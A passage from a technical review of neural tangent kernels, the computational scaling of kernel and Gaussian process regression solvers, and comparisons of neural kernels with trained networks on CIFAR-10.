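Θ(x, x′) = (2/m) Σⱼ relu(aⱼ·x) relu(aⱼ·x′) + (x·x′)(2/m) Σⱼ bⱼ² s(aⱼ·x) s(aⱼ·x′),

where s(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. The first sum comes from the output weights and the second from the input weights. Each is an average over m random units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value:

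Θ(x, x′) → K(x, x′) + (1 − ψ/π) x·x′.

For the two unit vectors at 60 degrees, the NTK is 0.609 + (2/3) × 0.5 = 0.942. The NTK of a unit vector with itself is 2, so dividing by 2 gives a similarity of 0.471, where 1 means identical. The NNGP kernel gives 0.609 on the same scale. With more layers, the NTK follows the recursion Θₗ = Kₗ + (1 − ψ/π)Θₗ₋₁, where Θ₀ = x·x′, Kₗ is the NNGP kernel after l layers, and ψ is the angle between the two inputs' representations after l − 1 layers.

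The kernel also stays constant during training because each weight barely moves. With 10,000 hidden units, the derivative of the output with respect to a typical output weight is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Moving every output weight by 0.01 in the right direction changes the prediction by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to fit a target of ordinary size. The weights start at a typical size of 1, so a change of 0.01 has little effect on the averages that make up Θ. As m grows, the change needed per weight shrinks as 1/√m.

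### Why the trained network equals kernel regression

Once Θ is constant, the equation for the predictions is linear and has an exact solution. Let X be the training inputs, and suppose the network's output is zero everywhere before training. At the end of training,

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y.

This is kernel ridge regression with the ridge set to zero. The inverse exists when the kernel is positive definite, meaning that the double sum in the definition of a kernel is strictly positive unless all the coefficients are zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel is positive definite for distinct inputs of length 1 if the network has at least one hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial. The infinitely wide network therefore fits every training target exactly, even though the loss is not a convex function of its weights.

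A real network's initial output f₀ is a draw from the NNGP rather than zero, so its output after training includes an extra term, f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X), which varies with the random initialization. Practitioners can remove this term by subtracting f₀ from the network's output, shrink it by multiplying the output by a small constant, or average it out over many networks.

Jacot and colleagues took the layers to infinite width one after another and considered a finite training time. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for ReLU networks of finite width trained to convergence. If all the hidden layers are wide enough, the trained network's prediction at a test point is, with high probability, within a chosen error of the kernel's prediction. The required width is polynomial in the number of training examples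 and several other quantities. Just to bring the kernel at the start of training within a chosen error of its infinite-width limit, their bound requires a width that grows as the sixth power of depth and the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error requires 16 times the width. These widths are sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

### The conditions

The equivalence depends on how the network scales its weights. In the NTK parameterisation, weights start with variance 1 and each layer divides its sum by the square root of the number of incoming units. Standard software draws smaller weights and omits the division. The two networks compute the same functions, but their gradients have different sizes, so they need different learning rates. Jacot and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0, which they compare to 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100.

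The learning rate must also be small, because above a critical value even a very wide network stops matching its kernel. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) found that weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, also breaks the match. Adding a ridge to the NTK instead penalises, in effect, how far the weights move from their starting values.

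The solution comes from a linear system because the loss is squared. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, a wide network's kernel can still stay constant for a limited training time, but the result is no longer kernel regression.

How wide a network must be for the infinite-width formulas to describe it well depends on its architecture. In *Neural Tangents*, Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained 100 networks of width 2,048 on noisy samples of a sine curve, and the average and spread of their predictions closely matched the formulas. Arora and colleagues got a much worse match with convolutional networks of 128 channels (the convolutional equivalent of width). They computed the tangent kernel from the gradients of a randomly initialised network and used it to tell photographs of aeroplanes from cars. For an 11-layer network that averages its features over the whole image,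 this kernel's median accuracy was 57%, hardly better than guessing, while the exact infinite-width kernel reached 95%. A kernel estimated from a single network of moderate size can therefore be a poor substitute for the exact one.

### Lazy training, and how to avoid it

If the weights barely move, a first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights w₀ describes the network well:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀).

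The right-hand side is linear in w, with fixed features ∇f₀(x), but still nonlinear in x. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearised versions for several architectures, optimisers and loss functions.

Training in this regime is called lazy, and infinite width is only one way to produce it. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that multiplying a model's output by a large constant α also makes training lazy, provided the initial output stays small. The weights then need to change only by order 1/α to fit the data. A demonstration in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) used a small network with α = 30, whose loss fell while its weights hardly moved. The rescaled networks of Karkada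 and colleagues were lazy in this sense.

A lazy network does not learn features, so it has the same limits as other fixed kernels. The NNGP kernel and NTK of a fully connected network depend only on the lengths of the input vectors and the angles between them, so they are rotation-invariant. On evenly spread inputs, they suffer from the curse of dimensionality however many layers the network has.

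An infinitely wide network can avoid lazy training if the factor √(2/m) is replaced by 1/m and the learning rate is raised in proportion to m. With 10,000 units, the output's derivative with respect to a typical weight is then about 0.0001, so the weights have to move by about 1, as much as their starting size, to change the prediction by 1. The input weights aⱼ can then turn towards directions that matter for the task. This changes the hidden features and therefore the tangent kernel.

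This is the mean-field limit. Its main disadvantage, according to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), is that its equations are much harder to analyse than a kernel machine. In deep networks, the usual mean-field scaling also makes signals or gradients vanish. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) credits a line of work that includes μP with finding scalings that avoid this and still allow features to change. With these scalings, settings tuned on a narrow network also carry over to a wide one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

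### Convolutional kernels and pooling

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each unit in its first layer responds to a patch, such as a 3 by 3 block of pixels. The corresponding kernel is the limit of infinitely many channels, or filters per layer. To compare two images x and x′, it keeps a table of similarities K[p, q] between position p in x and position q in x′, and updates the table layer by layer:

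1. Set K[p, q] to the inner product of the two pixels' colour values.
2. For a convolution, replace K[p, q] by the sum or average of K[p + s, q + s] over all the shifts s within a patch. The entry now compares the patch around p with the patch around q.
3. For a ReLU, apply the arc-cosine formula to each entry.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The patches that each entry compares grow with depth.

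Architectures differ most in the last step, which turns the table into a single number. A network that flattens its final features has a separate output weight for each position. These weights are independent, so products between different positions average to zero, and the kernel is the sum of K[p, p] over positions. It compares the top left corner of one image only with the top left corner of the other. A network with separate filters at every position would have the same kernel, so in this limit sharing filters across the image has no effect.

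Global average pooling averages the final features over all positions before the output layer, so every position shares the same output weights. Products between features at different positions therefore remain in the kernel, which is the average of K[p, q] over all pairs of positions.

For example, take two images of two pixels each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which show the same bright dot in different places. With a filter one pixel wide, the flattening kernel gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, as if the images were unrelated. The pooling kernel averages the four products 0, 1, 0 and 0, which gives 1/4. It also gives 1/4 when either image is compared with itself, so it does not distinguish them. On real images the edges make the match inexact, but the kernel still matches an object that has moved. Pooling made these kernels considerably more accurate at classifying photographs.

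Pooling also greatly increases the computation these kernels require. Without pooling, the final sum needs only the entries K[p, p], each of which depends only on same-position entries in the layer before, so the computation for each pair of images is proportional to the number of pixels. With pooling, the kernel needs entries for all pairs of positions, and the computation is proportional to the square of the number of pixels. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, this raises the number of entries per layer from 1,024 to about a million for each pair of images. Researchers had regarded exact computation with pooling as infeasible on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 until Arora and colleagues carried it out with a specialised program for graphics processors.

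### The Myrtle kernel

In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) built a simpler family of convolutional kernels based on the Myrtle networks, which David Page had designed to train quickly on CIFAR-10. They used only 3 by 3 convolutions, ReLUs and 2 by 2 average pooling. They removed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch of examples, and replaced max pooling with average pooling, partly because batch normalisation and max pooling have no clear counterpart for kernels. Myrtle5, Myrtle7 and Myrtle10 are numbered by network depth.

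These are NNGP kernels, so they describe networks with untrained hidden layers. A Myrtle network pools in stages instead of using one global pooling step at the end. Each stage averages over 2 by 2 blocks in both images, so one new entry replaces 16 old ones. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the table shrinks from 1,048,576 entries to 65,536, then 4,096, 256, 16 and finally 1, the kernel value. The computation still grows quadratically with the number of pixels because the early layers handle the full table.

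Shankar and colleagues also tried replacing the arc-cosine formula with a normalised Gaussian kernel, ‖x‖‖x′‖ exp(cos ψ − 1). For unit vectors 60 degrees apart, the Gaussian kernel gives 0.607 and the arc-cosine formula gives 0.609. At 90 degrees, they give 0.37 and 0.32. The Gaussian kernel was slightly faster and more numerically stable. Its ten-layer version, Myrtle10-Gaussian, is the most accurate of the family on CIFAR-10.

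### Software and other architectures

Researchers originally had to derive a new kernel by hand for each architecture, which according to Novak and colleagues could take experienced people weeks or months. Their library, Neural Tangents, automates this. The user describes a network layer by layer, and the library applies a translation rule to each layer that updates the NNGP kernel and the NTK together. For a fully connected layer with weight variance σ_w² and bias variance σ_b², for example, the rule is

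K → σ_w²K + σ_b², Θ → σ_w²K + σ_b² + σ_w²Θ.

Computing the NTK requires the NNGP kernel, so obtaining both takes no extra computation. If a layer has no exact formula, the library can estimate the kernel by averaging over random finite networks.

The same approach works for more than images. In *Tensor Programs I* (2019), Greg Yang proved that wide networks of essentially any standard architecture are GPs at the start of training, including recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) extends the result to the NTK. For a recurrent network, the recursion runs over time steps as well as layers. For a network on graphs, such as molecules, the recursion adds up similarities between the neighbours of two nodes. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have a kernel limit as the number of attention heads goes to infinity.

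## The computing cost of large kernel problems

Kernel ridge regression and GP regression both require solving the linear system (K + σ²I)α = y, where the matrix K + σ²I has a row and a column for each of the n training examples. The standard direct method is Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a lower-triangular matrix times its transpose. It takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations and needs the whole matrix in memory.

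| Training examples | Memory in double precision | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000,000 | 800 TB | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Memory usually limits direct methods before computing time does. A processor that does 10¹³ operations per second would finish the million-example factorisation in about nine hours, but the matrix would need 100 times the memory of a large graphics processor (GPU). *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (Rathore, Frangella and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of direct methods at around 10,000 examples. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) puts it near 50,000 for an ordinary CPU.

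Larger problems need a different approach. Some methods keep the full kernel matrix and solve the system iteratively to a chosen accuracy. Others replace the matrix with a smaller or sparser one.

### Variances, samples and tuning

One linear solve gives the GP's mean prediction everywhere. The variance needs another solve for each new input x, because k(X, x) replaces y on the right-hand side. With the Cholesky factor already computed, each of these solves takes only about n² operations, but an iterative solver has to start again for each input.

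Some applications need whole functions drawn from the posterior. The textbook method factorises the posterior covariance matrix of all the test locations, which takes time cubic in their number. Pathwise conditioning, which James Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this:

1. Draw a random function f from the prior.
2. Add simulated noise ε to its values at the training inputs.
3. Fit the gap between these values and the real targets by kernel regression, and add the fit to f.

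The result, f(x) + k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − f(X) − ε), is an exact posterior sample if f is an exact prior sample. Each sample requires one linear solve, regardless of the number of evaluation points. The spread of a few dozen samples gives an estimate of the posterior variance.

Tuning the kernel by marginal likelihood also requires log det(K + σ²I). Cholesky factorisation gives this with little extra work, as twice the sum of the logarithms of the factor's diagonal entries. Iterative solvers produce no factor, but they can still estimate the gradient of the marginal likelihood. Langrené, Warin and Gruet (2025) give the formula for this gradient in *Fast Gaussian process inference by exact Matérn kernel decomposition*. The difficult part is the trace of (K + σ²I)⁻¹ ∂K/∂θ, where θ is the setting being tuned. If z is a vector of random +1s and −1s, zᵀAz equals the trace of a matrix A on average,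 so a handful of such vectors gives an estimate, with one solve per vector. The optimiser repeats this at every step. Lin reports speed-ups of up to 72 times from a set of improvements that includes starting each solve from the previous solution.

Cross-validation has a similar problem, since trying L penalty strengths on each of F folds takes FL separate fits, each taking time cubic in n. The TorchKM library needs only one cubic computation, the eigendecomposition K = UΛUᵀ. In kernel ridge regression, for example, the weights for any penalty λ are then U(Λ + λI)⁻¹Uᵀy, which take about n² operations to compute. In *TorchKM*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tuned and trained a support vector machine on 20,000 examples with 1,000 inputs in 129 seconds. ThunderSVM, an older GPU library, took 581 seconds, and the widely used scikit-learn had not finished after eight hours. The saving applies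 only to tuning the penalty, because a new length scale changes K and requires a new decomposition.

### Conjugate gradients and preconditioners

The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess for α and improves it in steps. Each step multiplies the kernel matrix by one vector, which takes about n² operations, so t steps take about tn². If the program computes the kernel values in tiles and discards each tile after using it, memory grows only in proportion to n. In a benchmark on a 24 GB GPU, *Controlling False Discovery in Arbitrarily Structured Hypothesis Spaces via Reproducing Kernels* (2026) stored a single-precision matrix for 30,000 points in 18 GB. With tiles, it ran 100 optimisation steps on 500,000 points in 25 minutes using 5.5 GB. Recomputing the tiles made each step about 50 times slower than using a stored matrix of the same size.

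The number of steps depends on the condition number c, the largest eigenvalue of K + σ²I divided by the smallest. To reach a given accuracy, conjugate gradients needs at most a number of steps proportional to √c, and gradient descent a number proportional to c. If k(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues of K add up to n, so the largest eigenvalue of K + σ²I can be close to n and the smallest close to σ². With a million examples and σ² = 0.1, c can reach 10⁷. Reducing the error to 1% could then take about 8,000 steps of conjugate gradients or over 20 million steps of gradient descent.

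*GPU-Enabled Large-Scale Optimization Using Randomized Linear Algebra* (2026) points out that kernel matrices often have large condition numbers because their eigenvalues fall quickly. Because of spectral bias, an iterative solver then spends most of its time on the components of the solution that correspond to small eigenvalues.

A preconditioner is an easily computed approximate inverse that the solver applies at every step to bring the eigenvalues closer together. A common choice is pivoted Cholesky, which builds a low-rank approximation of K one column at a time, each time adding the training example that the current approximation fits worst. After r columns, the approximation captures roughly the r largest eigenvalues. If the largest remaining eigenvalue is 10, the condition number in the example drops from 10⁷ to about 100, and the solver needs fewer than 30 steps.

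In 2019 Ke Wang and colleagues used preconditioned conjugate gradients on GPUs to fit exact GPs to over a million points. Beyond that size, the n² operations in each step become slow, and the preconditioner needs a lot of memory. For 331 million examples, a rank-100 preconditioner takes up about 130 GB in single precision.

The multiplication can be much faster if the inputs have few dimensions or a regular structure. Take the Laplace kernel in one dimension with ℓ = 1. For a vector with entries vᵢ, the product at a point z is

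Σᵢ vᵢ exp(−|xᵢ − z|) = e^(−z) Σ_{xᵢ ≤ z} vᵢe^(xᵢ) + e^z Σ_{xᵢ > z} vᵢe^(−xᵢ).

After sorting the data, a program can keep both sums as running totals and update them with one addition per point. This gives the exact product in time proportional to n. Langrené and colleagues extended the idea to other Matérn kernels and to several dimensions, where the time grows as n(log n)^(d−1) for d inputs. They recommend it for fewer than about five inputs. Instead of a kernel based on the usual straight-line distance, the method requires a product of one-dimensional kernels or a kernel of the sum of absolute differences.

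When data lie on a regular grid, the fast Fourier transform reduces the computation to about n log n, and *structured kernel interpolation* extends this to scattered data by interpolating from a grid (*Lightweight Gaussian Process Inference in C++ on Metal and CUDA* (2026)). Lin reached five million examples using a different structure, in which the data come from a table of combinations, such as places and dates, that may have gaps.

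When data arrive in batches, the previous solution is a good starting point for the next. Dong, Lin and Hernández-Lobato (2025), in *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference*, added 100 data points to an initial 1,000 and found that starting from the previous solution made conjugate gradients up to 1.8 times faster and another solver, alternating projections, up to 19 times faster. Systems of 1,100 points are small enough to solve directly, so the benefit at large n remains to be measured.

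### Stochastic and sketch-and-project solvers

Stochastic solvers use only the rows of K for b randomly chosen examples at each step, instead of the full matrix, so a step takes about bn operations. But plain stochastic gradient descent converges very slowly on an ill-conditioned system. EigenPro, a family of solvers that Siyuan Ma and Mikhail Belkin began in 2017, estimates the leading eigenvectors of K and shrinks the gradient along them, as if their eigenvalues were no larger than the next largest eigenvalue. The solver can then take much larger steps without diverging.

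Lin's thesis develops stochastic gradient methods for GPs, including stochastic dual descent, which minimises a different objective that has the same solution but is better conditioned. Lin found that stochastic gradient descent often predicts well long before it converges. Its predictions are close to the exact ones both in regions with plenty of data and in regions far from any data, so most of the remaining error lies between these regions.

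Sketch-and-project methods do more work on each batch. ADASAP, the solver of Rathore and colleagues, repeats the following steps:

1. Choose b training examples at random.
2. Use their b rows of K to compute how far the current weights are from satisfying those b equations.
3. Correct the b weights by solving a b by b system, made from the kernel values among the chosen examples.

Solving the last step exactly would take b³ operations. ADASAP instead uses a low-rank approximation of the small matrix, which makes large batches practical. It also adds momentum and divides the multiplications among several GPUs.

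Rathore and colleagues ran ADASAP on 331 million New York taxi trips, predicting each trip's duration from nine inputs. They used three GPUs with 48 GB of memory each and batches of 165,000 examples. ADASAP reached a root-mean-square error of 0.50. Stochastic dual descent reached 0.52 at the best of three step sizes and 0.60 at a smaller one, and diverged at the largest. ADASAP matched stochastic dual descent's final error 14 hours sooner, in 45% less time, which implies roughly 17 hours against 31. Conjugate gradients ran out of memory. The run produced only mean predictions because the 64 posterior samples used for error bars on the smaller datasets did not fit in memory.

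On six datasets of 360,000 to 1.8 million examples, ADASAP had the lowest error or tied for it. Conjugate gradients tied with it on the two smallest. On the largest, which contains household electricity data, the error was 0.027 for ADASAP and 1.278 for conjugate gradients. All runs used single precision, which according to the paper suits stochastic methods better than conjugate gradients. The results therefore do not show how the two would compare in double precision.

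The paper also proves that sketch-and-project quickly finds the part of the solution that lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues fall as a power law, the rate does not depend on the condition number. The proof covers only the version that solves the third step exactly and doesn't use momentum, but Rathore and colleagues expect the result to extend to ADASAP.

### Fewer centres: the Nyström method and inducing points

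The Nyström method keeps all n examples in the loss but builds the predictor from only m of them, called centres:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼk(x, x̃ⱼ), for j = 1, …, m.

Let K_nm be the n by m table of kernel values between examples and centres, and K_mm the table among the centres. The weights then solve

(K_nmᵀK_nm + λK_mm)a = K_nmᵀy.

Fitting a kernel model with m centres to n training points takes about nm² operations with a direct solver, or nm per step with an iterative one. Each prediction also takes less computation, because it needs m kernel values instead of n. The model is less flexible, however, because m centres span at most m dimensions of the feature space.

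Falkon, published by Alessandro Rudi, Luigi Carratino and Lorenzo Rosasco in 2017, solves this system by conjugate gradients. Because the centres are a random sample of the data, K_nmᵀK_nm is roughly (n/m)K_mm², and Falkon's preconditioner uses this approximation, which involves only the centres. Falkon has to factorise and store the resulting m by m matrix, and it typically runs out of GPU memory at around 100,000 centres.

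*BLOKS* (Vitale, Meanti and colleagues, October 2026) removed that limit by dividing the centres into blocks and ignoring the interactions between blocks in the preconditioner. The linear system still includes these interactions, so the approximation affects only the speed of convergence. Memory now depends on the block size instead of m.

Bloks's developers compared their solver with four others on one A100 GPU with 64 GB. The Higgs task is to recognise a type of particle collision from 28 inputs, with 8.8 million training examples. Its score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The taxi task has 917 million training trips.

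| Solver | What it solves | Higgs score (time) | Taxi error (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falkon | up to about 100,000 centres | 0.8194 (7 min) | 307.9 (2 h) |
| Joker | random features | 0.8200 (47 min) | 307.8 (7 h) |
| EigenPro 4 | centres | 0.8104 (4 h) | training too slow |
| ASkotch | full matrix | 0.8237 (4 h) | prediction too slow |
| Bloks | more centres, in blocks | 0.8254 (2 h) | 307.0 (5 h) |

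ASkotch is a sketch-and-project solver closely related to ADASAP. It uses every training example as a centre, yet it scored lower than Bloks did with 400,000 centres. Vitale and colleagues suggest that its stochastic optimiser solved the system less accurately. It also shows the price of a full kernel model at prediction time: on the taxi data, it could not finish predicting about 200 million validation trips within 24 hours. (The taxi errors here are on a different scale from those of ADASAP, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable.)

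More centres improved results, but with diminishing returns. On Higgs, going from 200,000 centres to 3.2 million raised the Bloks score from 0.8232 to 0.8277 and the training time from under an hour to almost 15 hours. On the taxi data, Bloks took more than twice as long as Falkon to reduce the error by 0.3%.

GP users call the centres inducing points and usually choose their positions and the kernel settings together by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. The stochastic version processes B examples at a time, and each update takes BM² + M³ operations for M inducing points, regardless of n. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) found that this gives approximate error bars with little computation, while preconditioned conjugate gradients gives predictive means as good as the full GP's. For the largest training sets, though, computing the full predictive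 covariance by conjugate gradients was slower than using one inducing point for every ten training examples.

Inducing points work well for smooth functions but poorly for detailed ones. In *gp2Scale*, Noack, Risser and colleagues (2026) fitted the topography of the United States from 20,000 points. The inducing-point GP had an error of 266, compared with 150 for a method based on nearest neighbours and 136 for their own exact GP.

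### Random features

Random features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, approximate the kernel without using the data. The Gaussian kernel equals the average of

2 cos(ω·x + b) cos(ω·x′ + b)

over random ω and b, where the entries of ω are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ and b is uniform between 0 and 2π. Drawing q pairs (ω, b) gives q cosine features, and the method then fits an ordinary linear regression to them. This takes about nq² operations directly.

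With q random features, each approximate kernel value has an error of order 1/√q, or about 0.01 for 10,000 features, so each additional correct digit requires 100 times as many features. In Vitale and colleagues' Higgs experiment, adding features to Joker did not consistently improve its score. Random features are still very useful for pathwise conditioning, which uses them to draw a random function from the prior.

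### Partitions and nearest neighbours

A simpler way to save time is to split the data into p groups and fit a separate regression to each. This reduces the computation from n³ to p(n/p)³ = n³/p², so dividing a million examples into 100 groups reduces it by a factor of 10,000. However, each regression then uses only its own group's data. This does the least harm if the groups are separate regions of the input space. xRFM, a recent kernel method for tabular data, uses a tree to form such regions.

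Vecchia's approximation, from 1988, uses a different neighbourhood for each point. Any joint probability density can be written as a product in which each value depends on all the earlier ones:

p(f₁, …, fₙ) = p(f₁) · p(f₂ | f₁) · … · p(fₙ | f₁, …, fₙ₋₁).

The approximation conditions each point on only its k nearest earlier points. This requires solving a k by k system for each of the n points, or about nk³ operations in total. With k = 16 and a billion points, the total is only about 4 × 10¹² operations. Distant points can still influence each other through chains of neighbours.

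Dodge, Frank and Clark (2026), in *GraphGP*, scaled this approximation to nearly a billion points on one 80 GB H100 GPU. Their main contribution is an ordering of the points that makes neighbours quick to find and lets the GPU process large batches at once. They tested speed by drawing random functions at synthetic points in three dimensions, so the test did not measure accuracy on real data. The approximation suits kernels that decay with distance, and they intend GraphGP for mapping the gas and dust between stars.

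### Kernels that make the matrix sparse

The Gaussian and Matérn kernels never reach exactly zero, so K has no zero entries. A kernel with compact support is zero for any two inputs farther apart than some radius r₀. One example, from a family named after Holger Wendland, is

k = (1 − s)⁸(32s³ + 25s² + 8s + 1), where s = r/r₀,

for s below 1, and zero otherwise. Halfway to the radius, its value has already fallen to 0.06. If most pairs are farther apart than r₀, the program stores only the nonzero entries, and sparse solvers handle both the linear system and the log-determinant.

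The drawback of kernels that are zero beyond a certain radius is that they treat distant points as uncorrelated by assumption. In gp2Scale, Noack and colleagues address this with kernels whose radius varies from place to place, and with extra terms that link chosen distant regions. Training adjusts these terms, so the data influence which entries of the covariance matrix are zero. The GP is exact in the sense that the computation makes no further approximation once the kernel is fixed.

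Noack and colleagues' largest run used 10 million temperature measurements from across the United States and 1,024 A100 GPUs. Each training iteration took 477 seconds, or about 136 GPU hours, because the program must compute all n² kernel values to find out which are zero. After 500 iterations on a subset of a million points and 100 on the full data, the error was 2.8509, compared with 2.8602 for Vecchia's approximation and 5.90 for inducing points. This was a single run that had not finished training, and they estimate that a complete one would take about a week. It used the plain Wendland kernel, without the terms for distant regions. The 0.3% improvement over Vecchia's approximation is very small for so much hardware. The stronger argument for gp2Scale is that it lets users choose the kernel and noise model freely, while most approximations restrict that choice.

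Sparsity is also harder to find when there are many input variables, because the data are spread thinly and the radius has to be large to include any neighbours. On California house prices, with eight input variables, Noack and colleagues found Vecchia's approximation hard to beat.

*Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets sparsity by building the covariance from local basis functions at several scales, each attached to a data point. Training on n data points then takes time of order n log²n, without approximating the model. Each prediction takes on the order of logᵈn operations for d input variables, so prediction is again faster in low dimensions.

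### Numerical precision

Ill-conditioning also limits accuracy. Single-precision numbers carry about 7 significant digits and double-precision numbers about 16. Solving a system with a condition number of 10⁷ can lose 7 digits, which may leave none in single precision and about 9 in double precision. A larger ridge lowers the condition number but changes the answer.

GPUs are much faster in low precision. The large runs with Gaussian and Matérn kernels by Rathore and colleagues and Vitale and colleagues all used single precision, though Falkon was very unstable on one chemistry dataset. Low precision causes more problems with neural kernels. Their eigenvalues often follow a power law over several orders of magnitude, and Adlam and colleagues had to run conjugate gradients in high precision on CPUs. They also cite evidence that computing the kernel entries in single precision is enough to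 make predictions worse.

### The price of neural kernel entries

Computing one entry of the kernel matrix takes little more than an inner product for a Gaussian kernel, but the Myrtle kernel requires a table of similarities at every layer. Adlam and colleagues report that the full matrix for CIFAR-10 takes less than one GPU minute with a Gaussian kernel and about 300 GPU hours with Myrtle. For 60,000 images, the Myrtle time works out to about 0.6 milliseconds per pair.

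The solver therefore cannot recompute entries at every step. Adlam and colleagues computed each entry once, in blocks of 5,000 by 5,000, on many GPUs that did not need to communicate with each other. Their largest matrix covered five million examples and used a less compute-intensive convolutional kernel. It filled about 100 TB of disk, even though they stored only half of it because it was symmetric. During conjugate gradients, a host machine sent pieces of the vector to worker machines, which multiplied them by their blocks of the matrix and returned the results.

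Kernel entries that take a lot of computation also rule out tuning on the full data, since every new setting requires a new matrix. Adlam and colleagues used 1,280 training examples to choose the settings for the Myrtle kernel. To check how well small samples predict results on larger ones, they compared test errors on a protein dataset with 100 and 2,000 examples and found a correlation of 0.92 across settings.

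The obvious remedy is an approximation that needs fewer entries. Adlam and colleagues tried four on 1.6 million synthetic CIFAR images, using the tangent kernel of a ten-layer Myrtle network:

- the Nyström approximation of the kernel matrix
- subset of regressors, which builds the predictor from a limited number of centres
- separate regressions on blocks of the data
- a Bayesian committee machine, which combines separate GPs fitted to parts of the data.

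All four improved as the rank or block size grew, and the first two were the best. But even at 50,000, the largest size tested, all four still had a much higher classification error than conjugate gradients on the full matrix. A slowly falling spectrum would explain this. With 1.6 million examples, the full kernel can learn many eigenfunctions beyond the 50,000th, and they contribute to accuracy. A full matrix is not always better, since 400,000 centres beat a solver that used all the data on Higgs. In that comparison, the centres were about 5% of the training set, compared with 3% here, and the full solver was stochastic.

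Larger images would require even more computation. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 multiplies the number of pixels by 49 and the computation per pair of images by 49² = 2,401.

### How the cost of training a network grows

A neural network processes training examples one at a time or in small batches and never compares all pairs. For a fully connected network with P weights, one training step on one example takes about 6P operations, 2P to compute the output and 4P to compute the gradients. Training on n examples for E passes through the data therefore takes about 6PnE operations, which grows linearly with n if P and E are fixed. Memory use depends on the network and the batch size, and the data can stay on disk.

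The following counts are rough estimates for data with 100 input variables. They are based on 100 conjugate gradient steps with recomputed kernel values, 20 steps of a Falkon-style solver with 100,000 centres, and 100 passes over the data for a network with a million weights.

| Method | n = 1 million | n = 10 million | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesky factorisation | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²³ |
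| Conjugate gradients, full matrix | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 100,000 centres | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Network, one million weights | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

A kernel method with a fixed number of centres scales much like a network of fixed size. Its computation grows faster when the model has to grow with the data to keep improving, as it did in the experiment with 1.6 million images. Networks have to grow too, and developers of large language models often increase the number of weights roughly in proportion to the training data. The total computation then rises as n², as it does for conjugate gradients. However, developers can choose the size of a network, while a full kernel model always has one weight per training example and uses all the examples for every prediction.

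For neural kernels the difference is far larger. At 0.6 milliseconds per pair, computing the Myrtle kernel for every pair among 1.6 million images would take roughly 200,000 GPU hours. An ordinary convolutional network can train on the same images in hours on one GPU.

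## Neural kernels against trained networks on images

Neural kernels take so much computation that few people would use them on images unless they were more accurate than networks. The most direct test compares the accuracy of one architecture used as a fixed kernel with that of the same architecture trained as a network by gradient descent. Researchers ran most of these tests between 2020 and 2023, mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten equally common classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

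### The same architecture as a kernel and as a network

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee and colleagues compared three architectures:

- a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units
- a convolutional network with eight layers of 512 channels, which flattens its final features
- the same convolutional network with global average pooling before the output.

For each architecture, they computed the NNGP kernel and the NTK on 45,000 training images, solved the regression exactly, and tuned the ridge penalty on 5,000 validation images. They also trained finite networks on the same images with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay. A very wide network should match its kernel under roughly these conditions. They then added common training practices to see which made a difference. The kernel matrix for the pooling architecture typically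 took about 1,200 GPU hours to compute.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, without data augmentation. The kernel is the NNGP kernel, and each network figure is the better result from two ways of scaling the weights.

| Architecture | Kernel | Network, plain training | Network, tuned training | Average of 64 plain networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6 | 47.8 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
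| Convolutional, flattening | 66.7 | 60.7 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 78.0 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The fully connected kernel outperformed the corresponding trained network under every training method tested. But averaging the predictions of 64 networks with different random starting weights almost removed the difference. A single network's predictions still depend on its starting weights after training, and this variance accounts for most of its disadvantage.

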